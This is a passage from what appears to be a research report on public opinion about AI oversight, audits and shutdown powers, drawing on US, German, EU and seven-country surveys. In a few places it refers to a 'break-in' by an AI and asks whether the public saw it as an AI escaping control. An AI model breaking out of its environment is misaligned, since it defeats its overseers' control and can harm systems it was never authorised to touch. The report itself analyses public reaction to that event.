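Navigator's question is the most relevant of the three because it is directly about regulation. The 6-point rise suggests that demand for oversight grew, and majorities of Democrats (74%), Republicans (61%) and independents (56%) now want more. But the two surveys were ten months apart, so the increase could have happened before July. "More regulation" could also mean rules on jobs or privacy.

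In Reuters/Ipsos polls, the share calling AI's impact on society negative rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since the series began in March. The rise is not good evidence that the break-in changed opinion, because both polls came after OpenAI's disclosure and a 3-point difference between samples of this size could easily be chance.

Over a longer period, polls show no jump in concern. In autumn 2026, 62% of respondents told Reuters/Ipsos that AI could get out of control and endanger humanity, about the same share as in August 2025. *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (Ipsos, 2025) reports that in the August 2025 poll of 4,446 adults, 67% said AI would have unpredictable consequences that people would ultimately be unable to control, and 68% wanted the government to regulate it for public safety.

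All of these comparisons span months in which many other things happened. A survey already under way when the news broke could better isolate its effect. *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports one such survey, which Rutgers University conducted online with 5,154 adults between 5 July and 1 August. Overall, 59% favoured strict regulation, but that figure combines answers from before and after 21 July.

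Separating the two groups would give a much cleaner test, because everyone answered the same questions within four weeks. However, the early and late respondents may differ in other ways, since online surveys often fill up first with the people who are easiest to recruit. The researchers would have to check that the groups matched on age, party and use of AI. They would also have to choose a cut-off date, because some respondents would not have heard the news on the first day.

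The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), at the University of Pennsylvania, also has a useful baseline. It surveyed 1,320 people between 16 June and 19 July, finishing two days before OpenAI's disclosure, and repeated some questions from February and March. Comparing the two sets of answers can show whether opinion was already changing before the disclosure. If the centre asks the same questions again, it can check whether any later change continues that trend.

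### Why concern may have stayed level

One possible explanation is that concern was already so high that it had little room to grow. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from May 2023, 61% of Americans said that AI could threaten civilisation (The Star, *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say*, 2023). In a Fox News poll from December 2025, 8 in 10 voters preferred careful development of AI to rapid development (Balara, *Voters say go slow on AI development*, 2025). In May 2026, 80% of voters wanted regulation to put the public interest first, while 19% wanted it to promote innovation (Fox News, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, 2026).

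This explanation works less well for questions that state a trade-off and include "unsure" as an answer. In *AI Safety Toplines* (2025), from the American advocacy group Demand Progress, 54% of adults wanted more government oversight even if it meant slower progress, 23% wanted faster progress even with less oversight, and 23% were unsure. That left 46% who could still have moved towards oversight. Repeating this question after July would be a better test than repeating a question about a proposal that 80% or 90% already support.

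People can also become more worried without changing their answer. Someone who thought AI was somewhat dangerous in June and very dangerous in September will say "more harm than good" both times. Questions about emotions can detect some of this added worry. The Rutgers researchers found that the share of people who felt anger about AI rose from 19% in 2024 to 30% in the summer of 2026. Most of that period came before the break-in, so the rise is better evidence of AI's growing unpopularity than of the break-in's effect.

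If most Americans were following news about AI risk by September, it seems unlikely that nearly all of them had missed the break-in. The closest evidence of how many noticed it is the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, in which 69% claimed to have kept up with reports about leading AI developers urging a slower pace. That was a different story, and people tend to overstate how much news they follow. The poll also doesn't show how much people understood of the break-in, or whether they saw it as an AI escaping control or as one more computer hack.

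I find the breadth of the questions a more convincing explanation, but the report's evidence for it is indirect.

In an October ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems and 33% saw a high risk of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Someone who read about the Hugging Face break-in could reasonably become more worried about hacking without thinking extinction more likely. A question about AI endangering humanity would not measure that change. However, the poll has no earlier figure for hacking, so the 73% may have been just as high before July.

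Fear may also have less influence on support for rules than the affect heuristic would suggest. In the ABC poll, 65% of adults under 30 said AI was bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over. Yet in Fox's May poll, voters under 30 were less likely than those aged 65 and over to call AI regulation urgent (69% against 84%). The age pattern isn't consistent, since the oldest voters in the AI Policy Institute's June poll were both more worried and keener on an off switch. These polls differ in timing and wording, but together they give some reason to doubt that people who dislike AI more will always want more regulation. Experiments with alarming headlines can test this more directly, because the researchers decide who sees them.

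### How companies and the White House responded

Decision-makers reacted more visibly than the public did. OpenAI paused some of its training in August and again in September. Claims Journal reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to slow development of the most advanced models and called for stricter safeguards.

These steps went in the direction most respondents wanted, but a voluntary pause, unlike a shutdown procedure, leaves the authority with the company. The company decides what to stop, when to stop it and when to restart, and it can reverse its decision if a competitor pulls ahead. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. People with that view may welcome a pause and still want someone else to be able to order one.

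On 29 September, President Trump announced the White House Accord, an agreement with the heads of leading technology companies. The companies agreed to third-party safety assessments of their models and stricter internal controls instead of facing new federal rules. They would also meet regularly to work out best practices, elbalad.news reports. The accord is voluntary and includes no penalty for companies that fail to comply.

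Quinnipiac finished its interviews two days before the accord, so its respondents were not judging it, but their answers show what they wanted just beforehand. The outside assessors fit public preferences, since Navigator found that Americans most trusted independent experts from outside both the government and the AI industry to regulate AI. But such experts' independence depends on the terms they work under, and a company that chooses and pays its own assessor can look for a lenient one.

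The accord fits much less well with the public's wish for binding rules. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% favoured requiring companies to meet independent standards, and most voters in the AI Policy Institute's June poll preferred mandatory review to voluntary review. Under the accord, an assessor could find a serious fault and the company could still release the model without breaking any federal rule the accord creates. None of the reported measures would slow development or give an outsider the power to stop a system.

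Many Americans were already suspicious of rules from the AI industry. In June, Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) asked 1,690 adults about regulations the industry had proposed. Of these, 43% thought the proposals were mainly designed to benefit the companies, 9% thought they were mainly meant to protect the public, 15% saw both motives equally, and 33% were unsure. The president's backing for the White House Accord might reassure some of the doubters, but probably not most. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that 67% of respondents in the AP-NORC poll disapproved of how Trump was handling AI.

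This distrust is also awkward for supporters of compulsory oversight, since only a government can make an audit compulsory. Labow reports that 39% of adults trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, and 63% of voters in Fox's early 2026 poll lacked confidence that the federal government could regulate it properly. Yet most respondents in the September Reuters/Ipsos poll wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards. One way to reconcile these answers is for the government to require audits and independent third parties to carry them out, as in Illinois. None of the autumn polls described that arrangement to respondents, so its popularity is unknown.

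Malloy says that 7 in 10 would rather vote for a candidate who favours guardrails on AI than for one who wants to push ahead with it, though this doesn't mean AI would decide their vote. Navigator found that Americans increasingly want the president and Congress to make AI a priority, though it still ranks behind inflation and the economy.

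## German citizens on auditing, registering or banning police biometric identification

The American polls asked about audits, standards and bans in separate questions, often about different kinds of AI. In *Regulating AI-Based Remote Biometric Identification*, Kieslich and Lünich (2024) asked German citizens about an audit, a public register and a ban for one technology, so their results can show whether the same attitudes are associated with support for all three measures.

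Remote biometric identification systems identify people from a distance by comparing their faces or other physical features with a database of known people. AlgorithmWatch's *Biometric recognition systems* distinguishes this from unlocking a phone with a fingerprint, where the owner sets up the system and the data stays on the phone. Police want to use remote identification to find suspects and missing people, but critics say it invades privacy and discriminates.

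### Four scenarios and three measures

Kieslich and Lünich surveyed 983 German citizens online in June and July 2023, while EU lawmakers were still negotiating the AI Act. The respondents were a convenience sample of volunteers from an academic research panel.

Each respondent read one of four scenarios, in which police used biometric identification either live or on recorded footage, and either to catch serious criminals or to secure public events such as sports matches. The draft AI Act treated live use as unacceptable, with some exceptions, and use on recorded footage as "high-risk", meaning police could do it under strict conditions. If the public agreed with the lawmakers, respondents who read about live use should have been more in favour of a ban.

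Respondents then rated their support for three rules from 1 ("do not support at all") to 5 ("totally support"):

- **Ban:** "Remote biometric identification should be banned."
- **Audit:** Before introducing the technology, police "should be required to commission independent testing companies (e.g. TÜV)" to check its dangers.
- **Register:** Police should have to list their systems, and how they work, in a public database.

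The second rule is a mandated audit, although it applies to the police who use the system, not the company that developed it. The police would also choose their own tester.

Germans know the TÜV organisations, which are technical inspection bodies, from compulsory car inspections. Drivers must have their cars inspected even if they suspect no fault, and few people see this as an accusation. Mentioning TÜV as an example may have made the audit sound similarly routine. Kieslich and Lünich didn't test a version without the example, so its effect is unknown.

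Respondents could support all three rules, and some probably saw the audit as a fallback if the ban failed. Others who wanted a ban may have rejected the audit because supporting it would mean accepting that the police will introduce the technology.

### Who wants a ban and who wants an audit

Before rating the rules, respondents said how much they trusted AI and the police, and whether they thought the technology discriminates. The table shows how strongly each of these answers was associated with support for each rule.

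| | Ban | Audit | Register |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Belief that the technology discriminates | 0.413 | 0.124 | 0.151 |
| Trust in the police | −0.253 | −0.019* | −0.060* |
| Trust in AI | −0.178 | −0.036* | −0.020* |
| Live use rather than later analysis | 0.003* | −0.045* | 0.012* |
| Catching criminals rather than securing events | −0.011* | 0.056* | −0.038* |

*Too close to zero to rule out chance.

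These figures are standardised coefficients, which put all the links on the same scale by using standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how far answers typically lie from the average. The 0.413 means that if two people differ by one standard deviation in how strongly they believe the technology discriminates, but are alike on everything else in the model, their support for a ban would differ by 0.413 standard deviations on average. A coefficient of zero would mean no difference, and a negative one means that support falls as trust rises.

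Someone who scored two points higher on the discrimination questions would support a ban about 1.1 points more strongly on the five-point scale, but an audit only 0.3 points more and a register 0.5 points more. People who think the technology treats some groups unfairly may see little use in testing it if they expect the unfairness to remain afterwards.

Trust in the police was more strongly linked to support for a ban than to support for audits. With each extra point of trust, support for a ban fell by between 0.32 and 0.54 points, allowing for sampling error. For audits, the range was from a fall of 0.15 points to a rise of 0.08. A small effect is still possible, but an effect as large as the one for bans is very unlikely.

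The figures for trust are total effects, which combine two routes. People who trust the police may oppose a ban for that reason alone, or because they are less likely to think the technology discriminates. In Kieslich and Lünich's model, the second route accounts for about 45% of the link between trust in the police and opposition to a ban.

That calculation assumes that trust shapes beliefs about discrimination, which then shape support for a ban. The survey can't establish this, because Kieslich and Lünich measured trust and beliefs without changing them. People who already want a ban may call the technology discriminatory to justify their position, or their politics may explain both answers. The discrimination questions also came just before the questions about the three rules, so some respondents may have tried to give consistent answers.

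Some people tend to agree with whatever statement they are given, which could also have affected the results. The survey asked people whether they agreed with each discrimination statement and each of the three rules, so this tendency would have strengthened the links between them. It could account for some of the link between perceived discrimination and support for audits, which was already weak. It can't explain why trust went with less support for a ban, since it would have linked trust with more support.

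Trust and beliefs about discrimination may reflect how someone feels about the technology, but neither is the same as affect. The survey's closest measure of affect was a question about how worried people were, "intuitively", about security in Germany. More worried respondents were slightly less supportive of a ban (−0.076), while any effect on support for audits was too small to detect. Fear can therefore reduce support for a restriction when people are afraid of the criminals the technology is supposed to catch.

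People who often face discrimination may have the most to gain from rules against it, but respondents who reported more disrespect and harassment in everyday life were no more likely to support any of the three rules. This is weak evidence about whether personal benefit affects support, because the questions didn't cover treatment by the police or the reason for the harassment. Someone could score highly because of a rude boss, for example, without having any particular reason to fear police biometric identification.

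### Do trusting and distrustful people both accept audits?

Ratings of audits showed no link with trust in the police, which means that people who trust the police and people who distrust them gave similar ratings on average. Their reasons may differ, since those who trust the police might expect an audit to confirm that the system works, while those who distrust them might want a check on their power. Similar averages don't show that audits appeal to everyone, because both could be lukewarm.

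Opposite reactions among distrustful respondents could also cancel out, since some may welcome an outside check while others dismiss a test that the police commission. Kieslich and Lünich didn't ask people for their reasons, so the survey can't show whether this happened.

Kieslich and Lünich don't publish average support for any of the three rules, which makes the results on trust harder to interpret. They write that audits and registration also found support, but they don't say how much. If nearly everyone gave audits a 4 or a 5, the answers would have barely differed, and a coefficient near zero for trust would be unsurprising.

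Kieslich and Lünich report each coefficient both in points and in standardised form, and comparing the two gives a rough estimate of how much the answers varied. The standard deviation is about 1.6 points for both the ban and the audit, compared with 1.4 if equal numbers of people had chosen each of the five answers. So respondents seem to have disagreed about audits as much as they did about a ban, which counts against near-universal support for audits.

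The same calculation gives a standard deviation of about 2.05 for the register, but answers between 1 and 5 can't have one above 2. Kieslich and Lünich recorded "don't know" as −1, and their analysis most likely counted this code as a real score.

If "don't know" answers were also counted as −1 for audits, the standard deviation could be 1.6 even with almost complete agreement. For example, it would be about 1.6 if 46% of respondents answered 5, 46% answered 4 and 8% said "don't know", even though everyone with an opinion supported audits. The published figures therefore don't show whether support for audits was nearly unanimous or whether audits were as divisive as a ban.

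Counting "don't know" as strong opposition could also have distorted the coefficients. Women appeared less keen on the register than men (−0.112), but they may simply have been unsure more often, as American women were when asked about compulsory review. Older respondents appeared less keen on audits (−0.113). Kieslich and Lünich suggest this may come from disappointment with audits elsewhere, but it could also reflect uncertainty. Rerunning the analysis without the "don't know" answers and publishing the averages would resolve most of these doubts.

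For now, the safer conclusion is that trust in the police is linked much more strongly to people's views on a ban than to their views on an audit. A government looking for a compromise might therefore be able to propose an audit without first winning over people who distrust the police. The result may not apply to audits of AI companies, because trust in a police force is different from trust in a developer.

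### Why the scenario made no difference

Respondents who read about live use supported a ban about as much as those who read about later analysis. The difference was 0.01 points, and given sampling error, the true difference is plausibly at most about 0.2. A larger difference is possible for audits, where support may have been up to 0.37 points higher among respondents who read about catching criminals than among those who read about securing events.

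Kieslich and Lünich say it is unclear whether people couldn't tell the uses apart or found them equally risky, but they conclude that the result casts doubt on citizens' ability to take part in such detailed debates. That seems too harsh, because each person read only one scenario and so could not compare live use with later analysis. The descriptions were also nearly identical, and none explained that live cameras scan everyone who walks past, whereas later analysis usually follows a particular crime.

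People may also have strong associations with facial recognition that a short text does little to change. In a preliminary study for *Atlas of AI Risks* (2025), participants who wrote about facial recognition mostly described uses that the AI Act would class as high-risk, and they focused more on the risks than on the benefits or ways to reduce the risks. A respondent who already pictures a surveillance state may pay little attention to whether the software runs during the match or the day after.

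### What the AI Act settled

The final Act kept the distinction between live use and later analysis. It bans police from using live identification in public spaces unless it is strictly necessary and authorised for specific serious crimes, according to Biometric Update's *Germany considers allowing face biometric web searches by police, watchdog critical*. It also prohibits building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet.

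Later analysis remains legal as a high-risk use. Kieslich and Lünich write that the draft Act required high-risk systems to have a third-party audit and an entry in an EU database, requirements similar to the two milder rules in their survey. But respondents rated a public register, and Article 49 of the final Act puts police systems in a section of the database that the public can't see. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

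The Act lets Germany and other member states ban remote biometric identification altogether, as the civil liberties group Humanistische Union points out in *Haltung zeigen, Menschenrechte verteidigen, biometrische Gesichtserkennung stoppen*. The digital policy association D64 asked the German parliament for such a ban in *Menschenrechte schützen* (2024), arguing that the Act leaves too many exceptions for the police.

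heise online's *Data protection amendment* reports that some police representatives agreed with activists at a parliamentary hearing that biometric surveillance in public spaces should be banned. It would be worth testing whether learning this changes the minds of citizens who oppose a ban because they trust the police.

### Do people sort AI systems as the Act does?

*Do Citizens Agree with the EU AI Act?* (Lima, Gasiola and colleagues, 2026) compares public opinion with the Act more broadly, using answers from 1,413 people in Germany, France, Spain and the United States. The survey described 48 AI systems, of which the Act prohibits 10, classes 26 as high-risk and treats 12 as minimal risk. The prohibited systems included software that estimates from someone's personality whether they will commit a crime, and the minimal-risk systems included software that summarises books.

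Each respondent saw four systems chosen at random. For each one, they rated the risk to 13 rights and values, such as health and democracy, on a scale from 0 to 6, where 3 meant "moderate risk". They then said whether the system should be banned, "regulated in some way" or not regulated.

On average, people rated the systems that the Act prohibits as riskier than the minimal-risk ones, but the gap was small, at most 0.67 points (for the right to liberty). Most respondents wanted regulation for systems in all three groups. No prohibited system had more than about one in four respondents in favor of a ban. Germans and Americans were slightly more willing than the others to ban the prohibited systems.

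The preference for regulation over bans resembles American voters' preference for safety standards over a ban on more powerful AI. But "regulated in some way" was the middle option and could mean anything from a warning label to a yearly audit, so it was easy to choose. Respondents also made 52 risk ratings, and tired ones may have settled on the middle of the scale. Lima and colleagues described the prohibited systems neutrally because mentioning harm might have pushed people towards a ban. The Act prohibits some of these systems because of the harm they do, so respondents were judging milder versions of those systems.

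Lima and colleagues also asked how important ten of the Act's requirements were, none of which was an outside audit. Human oversight, the requirement closest to a shutdown procedure, was rated lowest, but its score of 4.05 on a seven-point scale was only about half a point below the highest. The item didn't mention stopping a system, so its low rank is weak evidence of what people think about shutdown procedures.

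The public isn't necessarily wrong when it disagrees with the Act. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) notes that EU lawmakers set the risk levels from the top down, and that neither they nor the Commission have presented a specific method for calculating risk. *Self-Service or Not?* (2026) reports that even people who build or use AI systems for a living find it difficult to work out which risk category a system belongs to.

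## Safety, innovation and who regulates: an experiment in seven countries

The German and European surveys varied the AI system and asked people which rules it needed. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg instead varied the regulation itself, in their conjoint experiment in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States.

### The choices people made

Each respondent compared nine pairs of proposals, three about AI in the workplace, three about policing and three about warfare. Before each set, they read a short text about the hopes and worries in that area, such as higher productivity and lost jobs. Every proposal had three features:

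- **Purpose:** The regulation would strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI".
- **Author:** Either government authorities or technology firms would develop it.
- **Level:** It would apply either nationally or internationally.

No proposal mentioned an audit or a shutdown. A government could pursue safety through either, but also through fines or warning labels. The second feature concerns who writes the rules, and a different body could check that companies follow them.

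### How much safety mattered

Respondents were 12.5 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if its purpose was safety rather than innovation. They were 2.9 points more likely to choose it if a government rather than a company wrote the rules, and also 2.9 points more likely if the rules were international rather than national. The regulation's purpose therefore mattered about four times as much as who wrote it or where it applied.

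The 12.5-point difference understates how often respondents chose safety when the two purposes competed directly. In about 43% of pairs, both proposals had the same purpose, so purpose couldn't affect the choice. In the remaining pairs, respondents must have chosen the safety proposal about 61% of the time to produce the overall result.

By the same calculation, Americans chose safety about 65% of the time, a much less lopsided result than in some polls. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports a Gallup survey in which 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% wanted the fastest possible development even with fewer rules. Innovation was probably easier to choose in the experiment because the innovation proposals didn't take away any protection, whereas Gallup's respondents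 had to give up some safety rules to get speed.

Careless answers could also have pulled the results towards 50%. About 39% of respondents failed a check that required them to tick only "Radio" and "TikTok" in a list of news sources, and respondents chose the first proposal in a pair 56% of the time. But when Lundgren and Tallberg excluded everyone who failed the check, the preferences became only slightly stronger, so carelessness doesn't explain most of the difference from Gallup's result.

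On a scale from 1 to 7, the least popular combination was national rules that technology firms develop to promote innovation, and even that averaged about 4.5, above the midpoint of 4. The most popular, international rules that governments develop for safety, averaged about 4.8. Lundgren and Tallberg take the high ratings as a sign of broad support for regulation. But rules that firms write to promote their own innovation would hardly restrict them, so a favourable rating for such rules is weak evidence of support for intrusive oversight.

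The preference for government was also less settled than the preference for safety. Respondents saw the three areas in random order, and safety was about equally popular whether an area came first, second or third. Compared with the first set of choices, the advantage of government over firms was 4.0 points larger in the second and 2.9 points larger in the third. Since this advantage averaged 2.9 points across all three sets, it must have been less than 1 point in the first. Many people may have formed a view on who should regulate AI only while answering.

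The preference for government over firms as the regulator also depended on where AI was used. Respondents preferred government by 4.6 points for policing and 3.4 points for warfare, but had no clear preference for the workplace. They favored safety over innovation by 12 to 14 points in all three areas.

### Differences between countries

The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to a proposal's chance of winning. A negative number means respondents leaned towards the opposite feature.

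| | Safety rather than innovation | Government rather than firms | International rather than national |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 | 0.4* |
| South Africa | 14.2 | −3.0* | 7.0 |
| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 |
| India | 3.0* | 1.6* | 5.4 |
| China | 1.3* | 10.5 | −4.0 |

*Too close to zero to rule out chance.

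Lundgren and Tallberg write that people in all seven countries put safety first, but the evidence for China and India is weak. The Chinese estimate is fairly precise, and the true preference is probably below 3 points. The Indian estimate is much less certain, with plausible values from zero to about 6 points. Few Indians with little education took part, so the weighting makes some of them count for as much as 17 average respondents. Without the weights, both countries show a preference for safety that is unlikely to be due to chance.

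Chinese respondents were nevertheless the most likely to agree that "AI requires regulation", averaging 5.6 out of 7, compared with 4.8 in India. They seem to want AI regulated without wanting safety to come before innovation. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India may place more value on technology-driven growth. Support for "regulation" does not necessarily mean support for audits, since a government can also regulate to build up an industry.

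Respondents in China also had the strongest preference for government over firms. Some of that preference could be caution, because people in an autocracy may hesitate to rank companies above the state, even in an online survey.

People in Brazil slightly preferred rules from technology firms, a preference that appeared for AI in the workplace but not for policing or warfare. *Governments want to ease AI regulation for innovation, but do citizens agree?* (2025), from the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc, reports that people in six countries, including Brazil, wanted government to decide when AI is safe. The two results are compatible, because a Brazilian may be happy for companies to write the rules on AI at work and still want the state to judge whether a system is dangerous. AlgoSoc's figures may be inflated, however, because it used agree/disagree statements.

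People can trust their government to regulate AI without preferring it to firms as the regulator. In a Pew survey of 25 countries, 89% of Indians trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, the highest share of any country surveyed, according to IT-Online. Yet Indians in the experiment didn't clearly prefer government to firms, probably because they trusted technology companies even more. Lundgren and Tallberg found this higher trust in companies in most countries, especially India and South Africa.

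### Who prefers safety most

Before the experiment, respondents rated AI on a scale from "always an opportunity" to "always a risk" to society, and said how predictable they found its consequences. People who leaned towards "risk" preferred safety over innovation considerably more strongly than those who leaned towards "opportunity". People who found AI's consequences unpredictable also preferred safety more strongly than those who found them predictable. Whether people were on the political left or right made little difference.

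This is roughly what the affect heuristic predicts, but the evidence is indirect. People can judge AI to be risky without feeling fear or dread. Lundgren and Tallberg also randomised the proposals, not people's beliefs, so they can't show that making someone more worried would change her choices.

Seeing AI as risky made much less difference to whether people preferred regulation by government or by firms, or national or international rules. Worry about AI may therefore help explain why people want oversight, but not who they want to provide it.

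Support for regulation in general also did not rise steadily with worry about AI. After allowing for age, education, country and other differences, people who saw AI as a risk scored 0.63 points higher on the seven-point regulation question than people who saw it as an opportunity. But people who chose the middle of the risk scale scored 0.21 points lower than those who saw an opportunity. Some of this middle group may have had no real opinion and ticked the middle of both scales.

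### Personal effects and self-interest

Lundgren and Tallberg also conclude that the preference for safety is strongest among people who see AI as "personally consequential". Their measure is narrower than this phrase suggests. In each area, they asked people how much AI would affect them personally, from "not affected at all" to "very much affected", and then whether the effect would be mainly positive or negative.

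The published comparison uses only the second answer. In all three areas, people who expected a negative effect preferred safety more strongly than people who expected a positive one. A programmer who thinks AI will transform her job for the better therefore belongs to the group with the weaker preference for safety, even though she expects a large effect.

The comparison leaves out people who said AI wouldn't affect them at all, because they didn't get the second question. Their answers would best show how people judge a rule that doesn't directly benefit them. If they preferred safety as much as everyone else, self-interest would explain little of that preference. Lundgren and Tallberg collected the answers needed to check this but don't report the result.

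People who expect AI to harm them may want safety rules to protect themselves, or they may think AI will harm everyone and want the rules to protect others. The result for warfare makes the second explanation more plausible, since most respondents probably don't expect to face an AI weapon themselves. A better test would compare people who think AI is equally risky for society but expect it to affect their own lives differently.

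People outside the labour force supported regulation about as much as professionals, office workers and manual workers did. Lundgren and Tallberg take this to mean that worries about job losses are widespread. The result also suggests that people can want regulation without having a job at stake, although some of those without a job may be students who will soon look for one.

The order of the questions could have made personal effects seem more important than usual. Respondents considered how AI would affect them just before they chose between proposals, and voters rarely think about this so deliberately. Since everyone answered the questions about personal effects first, the experiment can't show whether those questions changed anyone's choices.

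### The gap between elite and other respondents

Lundgren and Tallberg also compared 1,632 "elite" respondents, who were highly educated, had a high income and worked in a professional or managerial job, with 6,446 people who met none of these criteria. The elite respondents' preference for safety was 8.5 points weaker, and their preference for government over firms was 8.6 points stronger.

If this gap is real, it matters for mandated audits, because the people who write and enforce laws mostly come from the elite. They may be more willing than other citizens to weaken a safety rule for the sake of innovation, but also more eager to keep regulatory power with the government. They may still support regulation in general, since among otherwise similar people in the same country, those with high incomes scored about 0.6 points higher than those with low incomes on whether AI requires regulation.

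But the gap could come partly from the mix of countries. In the sample, 48% of Indians and 35% of Chinese respondents had high incomes, compared with about 13% of Germans, Britons and Americans. The elite group therefore probably includes a large share of people from India and China, the two countries with the weakest preference for safety. China also had the strongest preference for government. Pooling the countries could produce both differences even if the elite in each country had the same preferences as everyone else there.

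Weighting reduces the influence of well-educated Indians but changes the Chinese sample much less. Lundgren and Tallberg hadn't planned the elite comparison in advance, and they don't report it country by country. Country-by-country results would show how much of the gap remains.

### Whom Americans would trust to run AI

The experiment offered only governments and technology firms as regulators. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a survey that gave more options for who regulates. The research organisation RAND surveyed 2,000 US adults in March and April 2025.

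They first asked how important it was to monitor and oversee the most capable AI systems, those that "rival or exceed human levels of capability". On a scale up to 10, 78% of respondents answered 6 or higher, and 48% answered 10. They described the overseer as "a responsible entity", such as the US government or a non-profit organisation. Few people would object to oversight by someone responsible, so the wording probably raised the ratings.

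They then asked whom people would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. The most common answer was "none of the above". Among people who picked an option, more than half chose a multinational or public-private partnership. Smaller shares chose private firms or the US government. People could also choose a foreign government or say no oversight was necessary.

Sargent and colleagues treat choosing "none of the above" as having no opinion, which is probably right for some respondents. Women were less likely than men to choose a partnership or private firms over "none of the above", and they were also more often unsure in the AI Policy Institute's poll.

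Other respondents may have chosen "none of the above" because they trusted none of the candidates. Someone who rated monitoring 10 rather than 5 had nearly three times the odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above", but about 40% lower odds of choosing private firms over it. If "none of the above" reflected only a lack of interest, people who cared more about monitoring should have been more likely to choose every candidate over it, including private firms. A "don't know" option would have separated distrust from indecision.

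Multinational partnerships were surprisingly popular, given that the same people cared about American leadership. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72% rated its importance at least 6 out of 10. People who were more worried about China leading in AI were more likely to choose the US government or private firms, but no less likely to choose a multinational partnership. The Americans in the seven-country experiment had no clear preference between national and international rules, so there is little sign that they would reject an international body outright.

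People can trust an organization to run an AI system without trusting it to audit one. A public-private partnership might run a powerful system well, with the government supplying authority and the company supplying expertise, but it would have a conflict of interest if it had to audit the company that was its own partner.

### An audit without a named auditor

When a pollster asks about an audit without saying who will carry it out, respondents have to imagine the auditor. One person may picture a university scientist and another a federal inspector. Both can support "an audit", but each might oppose one done by the auditor the other has in mind. Support for an audit by any particular body could therefore be well below the level the poll reports.

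Gallup's results show how this can happen. Vigers and Lall report that 97% of Americans thought AI safety and security should be subject to rules. Respondents could choose more than one body to test AI systems before release, and 72% chose independent experts, 48% the government and 37% the companies themselves, so more than a quarter did not choose even the most popular option.

Other polls find similar support for independent experts. Fathom's *Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action* (2025) reports that Americans in both parties trust them to create safeguards, while trust in government and industry has stayed flat. When the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked who should determine how advanced AI develops, respondents preferred international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations to technology companies. Both organisations campaign on AI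 policy, but their results agree with Gallup's. However, "independent expert" is a flattering description, so people may trust an actual auditor less.

A federal auditor would start with less trust. The Next Web (2026) reports a Pew survey from February 2026 in which 67% of Americans had little or no confidence that their government could regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence that companies would develop it responsibly. Americans in the conjoint experiment still slightly preferred government to firms, but many may have distrusted both.

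Confidence in the government also depends on who is in power. Democrats are now more sceptical of it than Republicans, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). The Maryland surveys showed a similar shift in support for government audits. An audit law usually outlasts the government that passed it, so support for one that relies on a federal agency might move from one party's voters to the other's each time the presidency changes party.

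Choosing an auditor is harder still because developers sell their systems around the world. Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025) reports that a median of 53% of people across 25 countries trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. An American audit of an American model might therefore do little to reassure customers elsewhere.

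A conjoint experiment could measure these effects directly by varying who audits (a federal agency, a private firm, a university or an international body) and who may order a shutdown. Neither Lundgren and Tallberg nor Sargent and colleagues asked about a specific power to audit an AI system or shut one down.

In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), 89% of US adults supported mandatory review by independent evaluators before companies deploy their most powerful systems, and 81% would let the federal government block the release of a system "if it is found to pose a risk". Respondents had no "unsure" option on either question, which probably raised both figures.

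Verasight also asked whether people trusted the government or the AI company Anthropic more to determine if a particular model was safe. The government got 30% and Anthropic 14%, while 56% said they didn't know enough about the situation. So at least 51% of respondents supported the power to block releases without naming the government as the better judge of that model. These answers are consistent, because the question about blocking a release didn't say who would decide that a system posed a risk.

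## Frightening news and support for AI regulation

Experiments that give frightening information to a randomly chosen group can show whether fear changes what people want, which the surveys so far cannot. Psychologists used similar methods to study older technologies long before voters were polled about AI, and the affect heuristic is based on their results.

### Risk, benefit and time pressure

Alhakami and Slovic (1994) asked people to rate the risks and benefits of various technologies and activities, such as pesticides, and to say how good or bad each one felt. The more useful people thought something was, the safer they thought it was, and this pattern was linked to how strongly they liked or disliked it. In the real world, however, risky things are often useful, since people tend to abandon what is both dangerous and useless.

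Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) then tested whether feelings caused the pattern. In one experiment, some participants rated risks and benefits under time pressure. Feelings come faster than analysis, so people in a hurry should rely on them more. The inverse link between the risk and benefit ratings was stronger under time pressure.

In another experiment, participants read about nuclear power, natural gas or food preservatives. Each text described either the technology's risk or its benefit as high or low, and didn't mention the other. Reading that a technology was very useful could make people think it was less risky. Feelings can explain this, but so can inference, because a reader may assume that engineers work harder to make a valuable technology safe.

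Neither experiment covered regulation, so applying the affect heuristic to AI oversight is an extrapolation. People who feel negatively about AI should see large risks and small benefits in it, so they should see little to lose from rules that restrain it and be more likely to support them. Negative feelings about the regulator should reduce support, because an audit by a distrusted official seems both harmful and useless. People who are fond of a particular chatbot would be less inclined to support shutting it down.

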